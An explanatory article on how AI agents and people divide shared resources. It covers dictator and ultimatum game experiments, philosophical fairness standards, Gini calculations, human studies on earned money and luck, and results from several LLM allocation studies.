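# Fairness and allocation norms among AI agents that share resources

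## What it means to divide a shared resource fairly

Research on fairness among AI agents asks how software agents divide limited resources, such as money, computing time, tasks and goods, and whether their rules for doing so resemble the ones people use. It takes its standards from moral philosophy and most of its experiments from economics. A large language model (LLM) is a program, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that has learned from text to produce text. An LLM agent is a large language model that takes actions, such as paying, bidding, booking or sending messages, over one or more steps. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

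In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated a research group of 4 to 16 people who share an overnight computing budget. The budget is set in tokens, the small units of text by which providers meter the use of a language model. Each researcher gave a queue of jobs to a separate agent, which could submit, cancel, resize or kill jobs. The agent learned how much a job mattered only from the deadlines and consequences that its own user described. Each request was reasonable on its own, but together they exceeded the budget, so the agents' actions determined whose jobs would not run.

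### Three settings

An allocator is the person or agent that decides how to divide a resource, and a recipient gets a share but does not decide the division. Much depends on whether the allocator can keep what it does not give away.

An agent that divides a resource may also have a stake in it. In one environment of *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), two agents each run one of a department's two procurement desks. One desk holds the whole budget and can buy everything on its list. The other has no money, and the first must give up at least one item to share any of its budget. A gift therefore provides some information about how the allocator weighs the other desk's purchases against its own.

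A spectator divides a resource only among others, taking no share itself. The term comes from Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", a judge with no personal stake. Paliskara and colleagues created something close to a spectator when they replaced the researchers' separate agents with a single coordinator that received every user's request and had no jobs of its own. Because a spectator has no self-interested reason to skew the division, its choices show more directly which fairness rule it applies.

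In a common pool, several agents draw on one resource without an allocator. What one agent takes is unavailable to the others, and the division is determined by how much each takes. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) calls such a resource rivalrous, and scarce if there may be too little of it to meet everyone's needs.

Agents can treat one another evenly and still waste a shared pool, a problem that the other settings mostly hide. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each of 16 agents one job to finish on either of two simulated servers. In one test, nine jobs remained for the last round. One server could take six and the other two, so eight could finish. All the agents saw a record showing that the larger server, which had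 been down, was working again. In all 24 groups that ran Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 with this record and a description of how the server could recover, all nine agents chose the larger server. A lottery picked six winners, and the smaller server went unused. Every agent had the same two-in-three chance, which is hard to fault as unfair, yet any one of them could have been sure of a place by choosing the smaller server.

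How the agents are organized can change the result even when the people, jobs and budget stay the same. In *Worse Together*, with Claude Opus 5, a coordinator reached 64% of the best achievable job value on average, while a team of separate agents that could message one another reached 30%.

### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

Most measurements of stakeholders come from two small games. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with another, who must accept the result. In the ultimatum game, the responder can reject the proposer's division, in which case both get nothing. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, write the proposer's share as x, the responder's share as y, and the responder's reply as δ, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The proposer receives δx and the responder receives δy.

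Human proposers typically offer 40 to 50% of the sum, and human responders seldom accept offers far below 20%. If responders cared only about money, they should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this should offer the smallest unit available.

This makes a generous ultimatum offer hard to interpret, because a selfish proposer who fears rejection will make one too. *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991) gives a formula for the selfish calculation. The proposer picks the offer X that maximises u(M − X)F(X), where M is the sum, u is the value to the proposer of what it keeps, and F(X) is its estimate of the chance that the responder accepts. Suppose M is 100 credits, each credit has the same value, and a proposer puts the chance of acceptance at 20% for an offer of 10, 95% for 40 and 100% for 50. Its expected payoffs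 are 18, 57 and 50 credits, so it chooses 40 from these three offers even if it has no interest in fairness. In the dictator game, F(X) is 1 for every offer, including zero, so the same proposer keeps all 100.

Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, ran the ultimatum and dictator games for real money and got significantly different outcomes, so fairness alone could not explain what people did. They also found that the ultimatum result did not replicate when players were not paid, which is a reason to be cautious about experiments on agents whose credits exist only in a simulation.

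The dictator game removes the fear of rejection but leaves other pressures in place. Hoffman and colleagues suspected that some dictators gave to look decent to the experimenter, and when they ensured that nobody could know who had given what, about two-thirds gave nothing. Similarly, a language model may propose an even split because it recognizes the game and repeats a familiar outcome. Güth and Kocher counted more than 24,000 Google Scholar results for "ultimatum bargaining" in 2013, and the model has presumably learned from some of that literature.

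### Six standards and 100 credits

The games measure how much an allocator gives. Whether that amount is fair depends on the standard used, and the standards conflict even in small cases. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, hold 100 credits between them. They earned 60 by working (A earned 36, B 18 and C 6). The other 40 are a windfall, a resource its holder did nothing to earn, such as a refund from the provider.

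Equal division gives each agent 33.3 credits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* traces the usual case for equality to the idea that people are moral equals. That argument applies to software most easily through the users the agents serve. One complaint against equal division is that A gets less than it earned.

Division by contribution splits the credits in proportion to earnings, giving A 60, B 30 and C 10. *Equity versus Equality* (2020) calls this rule "equity" and treats it as the main alternative to equality when the amount to divide is fixed. The rule also applies to the windfall, so A gets 24 of the 40 credits that nobody worked for. It doesn't specify what counts as a contribution. Some philosophers would reward effort or the burdens a worker bears, and if C worked the longest hours to earn its 6 credits, an effort rule could reverse the ranking. The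 political philosopher John Rawls objected that people control little of what makes them productive. His objection also applies to an agent that earned more because its owner paid for a stronger model.

A third possibility is for the agents to keep what they earned and split only the windfall equally, which adds 13.3 credits to each agent's earnings and brings the totals to 49.3, 31.3 and 19.3. Robert Nozick's entitlement theory supports letting the agents keep their earnings, because it holds that a holding is just if its owner acquired it justly or received it from someone entitled to it, whatever distribution results. The theory gives no reason to split the windfall equally, and if the provider had made the refund as a gift to A alone, A would be entitled to keep all of it. People often divide a resource differently when they think someone has earned it, which experimenters call the entitlement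 effect.

Under the principle of need, a division is fair if each party has enough. If A's and B's jobs require 25 credits each and C's requires 50, they get those amounts, so C gets the most even though it earned the least. In Kuppler and colleagues' version, need is a threshold, and inequality above it does not matter. A threshold rule therefore gives no guidance on surplus credits, and if the three jobs required 120 credits, the agents would also need another principle to decide the division.

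The rule of helping the worst-off is most closely associated with Rawls, who allowed inequality only where it benefits those with least. For a fixed 100 credits, it agrees with equal division, because any departure leaves someone below 33.3. It differs from equal division when the way credits are divided affects how many there are to divide. If rewarding A's work enlarged the next pool to 150 credits, and C's share of that pool were 40, the unequal arrangement would be better under Rawls's rule than 33.3 each. A strict egalitarian might still reject it. Kuppler and colleagues describe the standard objection to doing so, called levelling down, which is that strict equality favours holdings of 1 and 1 over holdings of 1 and 10, although this makes nobody better off.

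The utilitarian standard favors the division with the largest total. Every division of the credits adds up to 100, so the standard can only rank divisions by what the credits produce. If A turns a credit into three units of work, B into two and C into one, giving everything to A produces the most, 300 units, compared with 200 under equal shares. Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a society like one person who accepts a loss today for a bigger gain tomorrow, when in fact some people lose and others gain.

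| Rule | A | B | C | Gini | Units of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, or helping the worst-off | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 | 200 |
| By contribution | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.33 | 250 |
| Keep earnings, share the windfall | 49.3 | 31.3 | 19.3 | 0.20 | 230 |
| By need (25, 25 and 50) | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0.17 | 175 |
| Largest total | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 300 |

Computer scientists add further standards. One is envy-freeness, which means that nobody prefers another's share to their own. Another is the Shapley value, which credits each member of a team with the average amount it adds to the result.

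### Computing the Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality. It is 0 when all shares are equal and rises towards 1 as one party holds everything. To compute it, take the gap between the shares of every pair, add the gaps, and divide by the number of holders times the total:

Gini = (sum of the gaps between all pairs) ÷ (number of holders × total)

Under division by contribution, the gaps are 30 (A and B), 50 (A and C) and 20 (B and C). They add up to 100, and dividing by 3 × 100 gives a coefficient of 0.33. When the agents keep their earnings and share the windfall, the gaps are 18, 30 and 12, so the coefficient is 60 ÷ 300, or 0.20. The coefficient is highest when one agent takes everything, and that maximum is 0.67 for three agents and 0.5 for two. A coefficient from a pair of agents is therefore not comparable with one from a group of twenty.

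The Gini coefficient also doesn't depend on which agent holds which share. If C received 60 credits and A received 10, the coefficient would still be 0.33, even though agents who contributed less would now receive more. A low value shows that the shares were close together, but not which rule, if any, produced them.

Designers who want both fairness and output have to trade one against the other. In *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) have a central arbitrator maximise (1 − β)U + βF, where U is total utility, F is a fairness score and β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on fairness. If we apply this formula to A, B and C, with total work as U and the smallest share in credits as F, it gives everything to A when β is below 0.75 and equal shares when β is above it. The compromise of 49.3, 31.3 and 19.3 never scores highest.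 A different fairness score would move this threshold or make the change more gradual, so the choice of score can matter as much as the weight.

### Regularities, norms and values

If agents A, B and C split every windfall equally for a month, they show a behavioural regularity. It is a norm only if they also expect equal splits from one another, and they may enforce it. If A took 30 of 40 credits and B objected, withheld help or reported it, that would be evidence of a norm.

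Agents can behave with perfect regularity without following a norm. In one version of their experiment, Ezaki and colleagues gave groups of 16 agents two servers that never failed, one taking six jobs a round and the other two, and showed the agents how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents went to the larger server, the ten it rejected all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all went back. The agents made the same choices because they all ran on the same model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, and had much the same information. They exchanged no messages and had no way to punish anyone, though an onlooker might have mistaken the pattern for a convention about turns.

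The ultimatum game comes closer to showing a norm than the dictator game because the responder can enforce the norm by rejecting an offer. A responder who rejects 10 credits out of 100 gives up 10 to deny the proposer 90. Experimenters can also measure expectations separately from behaviour. They ask participants how socially appropriate each possible division is, and pay them when their ratings match those of a randomly chosen partner.

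An agent's choice does not by itself show that it has a lasting concern for fairness that would guide it elsewhere. A developer or operator may have told it to share evenly in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Agents can also give quite different written reasons for identical gifts, though a written reason does not prove what produced the choice. In transcripts from *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, one agent wrote that it gave because it and the recipient worked toward the same goal, while another wrote that it gave because both parties were "effectively me".

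The way information is presented can, by itself, greatly change an agent's behavior. In another of the server tests, Ezaki and colleagues told Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that a failed server might recover, then showed them the same out-of-date capacity figures in one of two layouts. With a compact report, 1.4% of the agents tried the server. With a longer report that dated each figure and marked it as delayed, 99.3% did. Someone who had tested only one layout could have concluded that the model was timid or adventurous, depending on which layout they used. For the same reason, a 50–50 split under a single prompt is much weaker evidence of a stable disposition than a split that holds up across different wordings, stakes and recipients.

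## How people treat earned money and windfalls

The simplest human benchmark for an agent that divides money is the average gift in a dictator game. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled results from 131 papers and found that dictators gave away 28.3% of the money on average. About 36% gave nothing, so those who gave something gave well over 40% on average. An agent that always gave 28% would match the human average but would not behave like many of the people in these studies.

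The average also depends on whether the rules let dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it. Engel found that this option made no significant difference, but Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed the same experiments in 2014 and found that it significantly reduced giving.

In the standard game, the money is a windfall, so an equal split is the obvious fair answer. When someone has worked for the money, the players may disagree about what is fair as well as how much fairness matters to them.

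### Money that one side earned

Hoffman and colleagues gave the role of first mover to people who scored high on a general knowledge quiz, and stressed in the instructions that these people had earned it. The quiz winners behaved significantly more selfishly than first movers usually do. However, they had earned only the role, and the experimenter still provided the money.

In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) had dictators earn the money they would divide by taking a 17-question exam. When nobody, including the experimenter, could trace a decision to a person, 95% of these dictators gave nothing. About 40% had shared windfall money in an earlier experiment with similar anonymity, so earning the money removed most of the giving that remained under anonymity.

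Oxoby and Spraggon (2004), in *Yours, Mine, and Ours*, used 168 pairs of students to compare how dictators divided money that they had earned, money that the recipient had earned, and money that nobody had earned. In one version the dictator took a 20-question exam, in another the recipient took it, and in a third nobody did and the sums were random. Up to 8 correct answers were worth $10, 9 to 14 were worth $20, and 15 or more were worth $40. Dictators dividing a recipient's earnings could look through the exam first to get an idea of how hard it was. The instructions never used the word "earned".

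Every dictator who had earned the money kept all of it. When the recipient had earned it, how the dictator divided it depended on the size of the sum.

| Sum to divide | Gave nothing (windfall) | Gave nothing (recipient earned it) | Gave more than half (recipient earned it) | Most common gift (recipient earned it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 35% | 38% | 13% | 0% |
| $20 | 26% | 3% | 31% | 50% |
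| $40 | 11% | 0% | 63% | 75% |

No dictator gave more than half of a windfall. When the sum was $10, gifts to recipients who had taken the exam did not differ significantly from gifts out of a windfall, plausibly because $10 was no evidence of work. Someone who guessed every answer would expect to get four right, which was enough to produce $10.

Oxoby and Spraggon interpret the larger gifts as reciprocity, with dictators repaying the trust that recipients showed by working hard even though a stranger could take everything. But the most common gift left the dictator with exactly $10 at all three levels, so dictators may instead have felt free to keep the $10 that required no effort and obliged to return the rest. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

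An older experiment found a smaller effect. As Oxoby and Spraggon describe it, Ruffle (1998) ranked recipients by their quiz scores and had dictators divide $10 with those in the top half and $4 with the others. Dictators gave high scorers 45% on average and low scorers 23%, compared with 34% when recipients took no test and chance set the amount. Oxoby and Spraggon attribute their stronger results to larger sums and to a payment rule based on absolute scores, which gave dictators more information about how hard the recipient had worked.

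### Earned roles in the ultimatum game

The evidence for an entitlement effect is much weaker in the ultimatum game. *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* persuaded many researchers that proposers offer less when they have earned their role. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* describes three attempts to find this effect, two in the laboratory and one online, with more than 1,250 participants in total, but none of them found it. The researchers originally set out to study gender differences, not to overturn the effect.

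This is a serious problem for the claim about roles, but it does not invalidate the dictator results. Winning a role gives someone a weaker claim to the money than producing it does. Fear of rejection may also keep offers high even when proposers feel entitled to more. Hoffman and colleagues also combined the quiz with instructions about having earned the role, so their result does not show what effect the quiz would have had alone.

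Siebert and Childs (2024), in *Preferences for and Productivity Consequences of Different Fairness Paradigms of Income Distribution*, separately varied where the money came from and how roles were assigned. They put 114 students into groups of three, and everyone spent part of each round substituting codes for letters. One member then proposed a three-way division, a second could reject it, and the third had no say. The group either received a fixed 105 units or earned 5 units for each code, and either chance or performance on the task determined the roles.

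Responders never rejected a split proportional to the work each person had done, even when the task affected neither the money nor the roles. But they rejected nearly a third of equal splits when the group had earned the money and chance had assigned the roles. That figure comes from a small sample, since the nine groups in that condition made 90 proposals, of which at most about 15 were equal splits. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people consider a 50–50 split fair in every setting.

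### When both sides contribute

Who has the stronger claim to money is fairly clear when one person produced all of it, but less clear when both people contributed and one was luckier. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues studied the second case in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), with 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school. Each student received 300 kroner, about $50, and chose how much to invest in each of two games. Chance decided whether an investment doubled or quadrupled. Each student then proposed how to divide the income that the two players in a game had produced together.

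The researchers considered three ideals of a fair share. Strict egalitarians split the income equally. Libertarians split it by contribution, including the part due to a lucky rate of return. Liberal egalitarians hold people responsible only for their choices, so they divide the income in proportion to what each person invested.

People also want money for themselves, so the model combines the two motives:

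V = γy − β(y − m)² ÷ 2X

Here X is the total income, y is the amount the person keeps, and m is the amount the person considers fair to keep. The weights γ and β show how much the person cares about income and about fairness. Because the gap between y and m is squared, the penalty for taking slightly too much is small, but it grows increasingly fast as the person takes more.

To find the best choice, take the derivative of V with respect to y, which is γ − β(y − m)/X, and set it to zero. This gives:

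y = m + (γ/β)X

People take what they consider fair plus a fixed fraction of the total. If the formula gives more than X, they keep everything. A person with no concern for fairness also keeps everything, because β is then zero and V rises with every unit kept.

Suppose A invests 20 credits at a return of 4 and B invests 10 at a return of 2. A produces 80 and B produces 20, so the total, X, is 100. A's fair share is 50 for an egalitarian and 80 for a libertarian. For a liberal egalitarian it is 66.7, because A made two-thirds of the investment. The estimates of Cappelen and colleagues imply that γ/β is about 0.13 for the median participant, so the markup here is 13 credits.

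| Ideal | A's fair share | A keeps | A gives | B's fair share | B keeps | B gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 50 | 63 | 37 | 50 | 63 | 37 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 66.7 | 79.7 | 20.3 | 33.3 | 46.3 | 53.7 |
| Libertarian | 80 | 93 | 7 | 20 | 33 | 67 |

The columns for B show the results when B decides and holds the same ideal. The average of A's gift and B's gift is 37 credits under all three ideals, so the average gift is not enough to identify which ideal people hold.

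A single choice is also not enough to identify A's fairness norm. If A keeps 80 credits, A could be a libertarian who takes no markup or an egalitarian who takes a markup of 30. If A and B swapped places, a libertarian A would keep 20 credits, while an egalitarian A would still keep 80. The experiment therefore had to vary the investments and the rates of return.

The students gave away 27.1% on average, close to Engel's figure. They gave nothing in 31% of their proposals and split the income in half in 27%. The researchers estimated that 43.5% of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. The standard errors are 7 to 9 percentage points, so the order of the first two groups is uncertain. These estimates also depend on the model, because 75 of the 96 students gave less than any of the three ideals required, and their choices did not reveal which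 ideal each student held.

Most of the students seem to have taken more than they thought fair without changing their view of what was fair. Cappelen and colleagues calculated that if the students had adopted whichever ideal paid them most, they could have justified keeping 59.3% on average, instead of 50%, in games where the players differed in investment or luck. The students kept 73% in those games and 71% in games where the players were identical, a difference that was not statistically significant.

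These estimates do not fit easily with Oxoby and Spraggon's results. A libertarian or a liberal egalitarian who had earned the whole sum could think it fair to keep it all, but a strict egalitarian should have shared some of it unless the markup used up the other half. If more than two-fifths of people were strict egalitarians, at least a few of the Canadian dictators should have given something, but none did. The two groups of students may have differed, or some people may favour equal shares only when both sides have contributed.

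### Merit and luck, judged by spectators

Selfishness complicates every result so far. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden removed it in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism* (2020) by leaving the choice to spectators who had nothing to gain, about 1,000 in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. They first hired 1,334 online workers, matched them in pairs for each task and assigned $6 to one and nothing to the other. Each spectator saw one pair and could move money between the two workers. Some spectators learned that the winner had been chosen by luck, and others that the winner had been more productive. A third group also saw a lucky winner, but redistributing reduced the pair's total payment.

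Americans left an average inequality of 0.43 and Norwegians 0.24, measured by a Gini coefficient scaled so that 1 means one worker gets everything. On this scale, values are twice as large as those from the two-person formula in the previous section. If the workers share $6, 0.43 corresponds to about $4.30 for one and $1.70 for the other, and 0.24 to about $3.70 and $2.30.

American and Norwegian spectators both accepted far more inequality when it came from productivity than from luck. The cost of redistribution made almost no difference. An estimated 37.5% of Americans and 42.5% of Norwegians were meritocrats, who accept inequality from productivity and reject inequality from luck. The countries differed more in the other groups, with more Americans accepting both kinds of inequality and more Norwegians rejecting both.

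*Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) combined four representative American samples and found an average coefficient of 0.29 when luck picked the winner and 0.57 when performance did. On average, spectators gave the winner of a coin flip about $3.90 of the $6 and the better performer about $4.70, leaving roughly $1.30 for the worker who had done less.

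The same researchers ran the experiment with 271 MBA students at Cornell University, who left more inequality than the general public did, whether the winners were lucky (0.43) or productive (0.61). Unlike the public, the students left much more inequality in place when the loser gained only 50 cents for each dollar the winner gave up. About 44% of the students fitted none of the standard types. Many in this group took more from lucky winners than from productive ones, but still left the lucky winners with more than the losers.

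*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, suggests that the American pattern is far from universal. It gathered choices from more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Across the whole sample, the source of inequality again mattered much more than the cost of reducing it. Countries differed mainly in whether people thought inequality caused by luck was fair. The meritocratic view was most common in the West, though many countries had substantial numbers of people who accepted inequality from both luck and merit, or from neither.

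*Luck or merit?*, AlphaGalileo's press release on the study's publication in September 2026, reports that people in China and India were highly accepting of luck, and that most opposed redistributing what others had gained by chance. The merit view was particularly strong in Switzerland. The researchers have not established why countries differ, and they plan to examine religious beliefs as one possible factor. Comparisons with AI therefore depend a good deal on which people serve as the benchmark. An agent that leaves a lottery winner's money alone departs from the average American choice but agrees with the majority in India.

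### When luck and effort are intertwined

Most advantages outside the laboratory involve both luck and effort. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, tested how people judge such cases. They paired 2,400 workers to compete for a prize and asked 1,170 American spectators to divide it.

In the "lucky outcomes" condition, either a coin flip or the number of completed tasks decided which worker in a pair won, and spectators knew the chance that the coin had decided it. In the "lucky opportunities" condition, the researchers multiplied each worker's completed tasks by a randomly assigned number, and the worker with the higher product won. Spectators could see the multipliers but not how many tasks either worker had completed.

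A spectator who wants to reward performance has to estimate π, the chance that the winner was really the better performer. If f is the share the spectator thinks the worse performer deserves, the best share to give the loser is:

r = πf + (1 − π)(1 − f)

A spectator who thinks the worse performer should get 20% of the money would base the loser's share on π, the probability that the winner performed better. If the winner certainly performed better, π is 1 and the loser gets 20%. If a coin decided the winner, π is 0.5 and the loser gets half. If there is an even chance that a coin decided the winner, π is 0.75 and the loser gets 35%.

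Multipliers make π harder to estimate. For example, one worker's tasks might count 1.2 times as much as the other's, and this advantage might let the favoured worker win 75% of the time. Because the multipliers were assigned at random, the favoured worker does more work in only half of all pairs. So π is 50/75, or two-thirds, and the loser should get 40%. A 20% advantage introduces as much luck as deciding two-thirds of the contests by coin flip. A much bigger advantage adds comparatively little luck, because π cannot fall below one-half.

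Spectators increased the loser's share roughly linearly as the difference between the multipliers grew, so they underestimated how much a small advantage matters. On average, they gave the loser 27.6% of the earnings under lucky outcomes and 23.3% under lucky opportunities. For each 10% increase in the chance that the better performer had lost, they moved another 3.7 percentage points of the earnings to the loser under lucky outcomes and 2.0 under lucky opportunities. When it was certain that the winner had done more work, the loser's share did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

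Two further treatments suggest that the gap does not mainly reflect a moral view that people deserve what they make of their opportunities, however unequal. In one, Preuss and colleagues told spectators how likely it was that the better performer had won, and the gap shrank significantly. In the other, workers learned their multipliers only after finishing, so an advantage could not have changed how hard anyone worked. Spectators still made much the same choices as before.

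## How an AI agent splits money between itself and another

A language model can play the dictator game in a single exchange. In the typical version used in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the system prompt describes the model as a decision maker paired with another player. The user's message asks it to divide $100 and to reply with only a whole number, the amount for the other player. The researchers record a reply of 50 as a gift of 50%, but no money changes hands.

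### What "keeping" means

Unlike a person, a model in this experiment can't spend the money it keeps, because it has no account and nothing to buy. "Keeping" $50 means only that it wrote 50 when it could have written 100. Generosity normally involves giving something up, and it isn't clear that the model does.

How an agent splits money matters more in some settings than in others. An agent that bargains for a user can cost that user money, and an agent that needs a budget for its task may fail if it gives the budget away. Some experimenters ask the model to answer as if it were a human who will receive cash, so its answer is closer to a guess about what a person would do.

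*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models did better work when offered outcomes that they had consistently favored in paired choices. None of them reliably did. They did write better when the researchers urged them to or gave them a relevant role to play, so they were not already working at their limit. If the same is true of money in a game, a model that keeps $70 of $100 does not necessarily want the money.

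### The pull towards an even split

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator's instructions and gave each one to a model ten times, to average out the effects of small changes in wording. They tested DeepSeek V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Several are small or cheap models, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

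By default, the model divided $10 and had the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The researchers varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time, with eight versions of each. The units included several currencies, liters of water and kilograms of rice. The models answered in their own words, and each then converted its own answers into figures. This is a weakness because no second model checked the conversion.

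Most of the models tended to split the resource 50–50 whatever the system prompt, amount or unit. When they split it unevenly, they usually gave away more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Qwen was the exception and kept the larger share more often than the others did. People in dictator games give about 28% on average, so Einwiller and colleagues describe the models as more altruistic than people. They also list other explanations, such as the models having no self-interest or treating an equal split as a safe answer.

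Some models were much more consistent than others. Claude and DeepSeek almost always split the money close to 50–50, while Grok, Gemini and to some extent Mixtral were erratic. Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although both names refer to the same currency. It also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people usually become less generous.

Short system prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral. Einwiller and colleagues also tried four longer prompts based on ones that companies use in their products. DeepSeek's prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama noticeably more generous, and Grok's prompt did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama. Claude's prompt had no significant effect on any of the models. The size of these effects is uncertain for Llama and DeepSeek, because the researchers also list Llama among the models that barely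 responded to system prompts and describe DeepSeek as stable in every setting.

None of these product prompts was written for the dictator game, so a company could unintentionally change how its agent divides money by giving it longer general instructions.

### Larger stakes and opponents who can refuse

Two studies from 2026 varied the amount of money much more widely and let the other player reject the offer. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in the ultimatum game with sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. The researchers ran each combination at least 50 times and also asked each model, as responder, for the lowest share it would accept.

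| Model | Average offer | Lowest share it would accept, on average | Payoff forgone when playing for itself against another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 47.2% |

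The averages in the second column combine very different offers. Llama 3.3 averaged 44%, similar to a typical human offer, but seldom made offers near that figure. Araujo and Uhlig's estimates imply that it offered another AI about 92% of $10 when playing for itself, and about 20% when advising a person. The DeepSeek model, playing for itself against another AI, offered about 54% of $10 but only 6% of $10,000. Against a person, it offered half at every stake.

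Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the sum grew. GPT-5 mini offered little whatever the sum. Gemma offered a larger share on average as the sum grew, mainly because it advised people to offer an AI a much larger share of larger sums.

Araujo and Uhlig call the pattern of offering more than half the "altruistic mode". The models' written reasons for these offers concern the risk of rejection more often than kindness, though they are not proof of what produced the offers. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 of $10 and offer the other $9 to an AI, to make it likely that the person would get something. This is poor advice for a selfish player, because offering $9 leaves at most $1, and an even split would earn more on average unless the responder had less than a 20% chance of accepting it. Some of the reasons also contained plain errors, such as the claim that a very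 generous split is a Nash equilibrium (an outcome in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone).

The last column of the table shows how much money these offers cost the proposer. Araujo and Uhlig assume that a person accepts any offer of at least 25%, and that an AI responder has the same threshold as the model making the offer. The best possible payoff is what remains after an offer exactly at the threshold, which is $75 when the proposer splits $100 with a person. An even split leaves $50, so the proposer forgoes a third of the possible payoff. An offer of $20 counts as rejected in the calculation, so the proposer forgoes the full $75.

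Models playing for themselves usually lost a larger share of the possible payoff when the responder was a person, with losses of 60% for GPT-5 mini and 97% for Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 gave away too much, while GPT-5 mini offered people only about 17% on average, so much of its loss probably comes from offers that the calculation counts as rejected. When the DeepSeek model advised a person facing an AI, it recommended offering about 10%, which was below its own threshold, and the calculation gave it a loss of 100%. The models often bargained badly under the calculation's assumptions, but the size of the loss does not measure generosity.

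Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) compared models with people more closely in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They adapted the instructions from a 2011 experiment in northeast India, in which villagers played the ultimatum game for 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. The researchers added a stake of 200,000 rupees and ran ten models 150 times in each condition. They also wrote a version for the dictator game.

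The villagers had offered 19% on average, much less than the 40 to 50% typical of other ultimatum experiments. One likely reason is that the villagers were told in the instructions that the lowest offer would earn the proposer the most money if the responder cared only about earnings. The models were told the same thing and promised payment in cash.

| Model | Average ultimatum offer | Offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game |
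|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the largest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| *People in the 2011 experiment* | *19%* | *Played only the ultimatum game* |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

The villagers offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, but of the ten models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the same steady decline. Most of the other models' offers rose and fell without a clear pattern. Nine of the ten models also offered less when the prompt mentioned that they already had 493 rupees, although existing wealth had made no significant difference to the villagers' offers.

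Five models gave more in the dictator game, where the other player cannot reject the split, than in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure to understand how the games differ. That may be correct, but the wording of the prompts could also have contributed. The ultimatum prompt contains a longer argument for the lowest offer than the dictator prompt does, so a model that simply follows suggestions in its instructions would offer less in the ultimatum game.

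### When another agent asks for the money

The recipient can't argue for a share in these games, but in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) let one agent ask another for a donation. They told the agent with the money that it had won $100 in a lottery and could donate if it thought that reasonable, but that it should prioritize keeping as much as possible. The requester raised money either for one person in need or for a group in a humanitarian crisis, and could not lie or make threats. Each agent had up to ten turns.

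Fifteen agents played 1,049 games against each other, both as the holder of the money and as the requester. The holder's identity explained 47% of the variation in the share transferred, while the requester's identity explained only 2%. Part of this gap came from a few extreme agents, including two that the researchers had trained. Without those agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

Five models received the same instruction to keep the money. Grok 4.1 Fast gave away nothing, Grok 4 gave 0.3% on average, GPT-5.4 gave 12%, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 30% and Mistral Nemo gave 43%.

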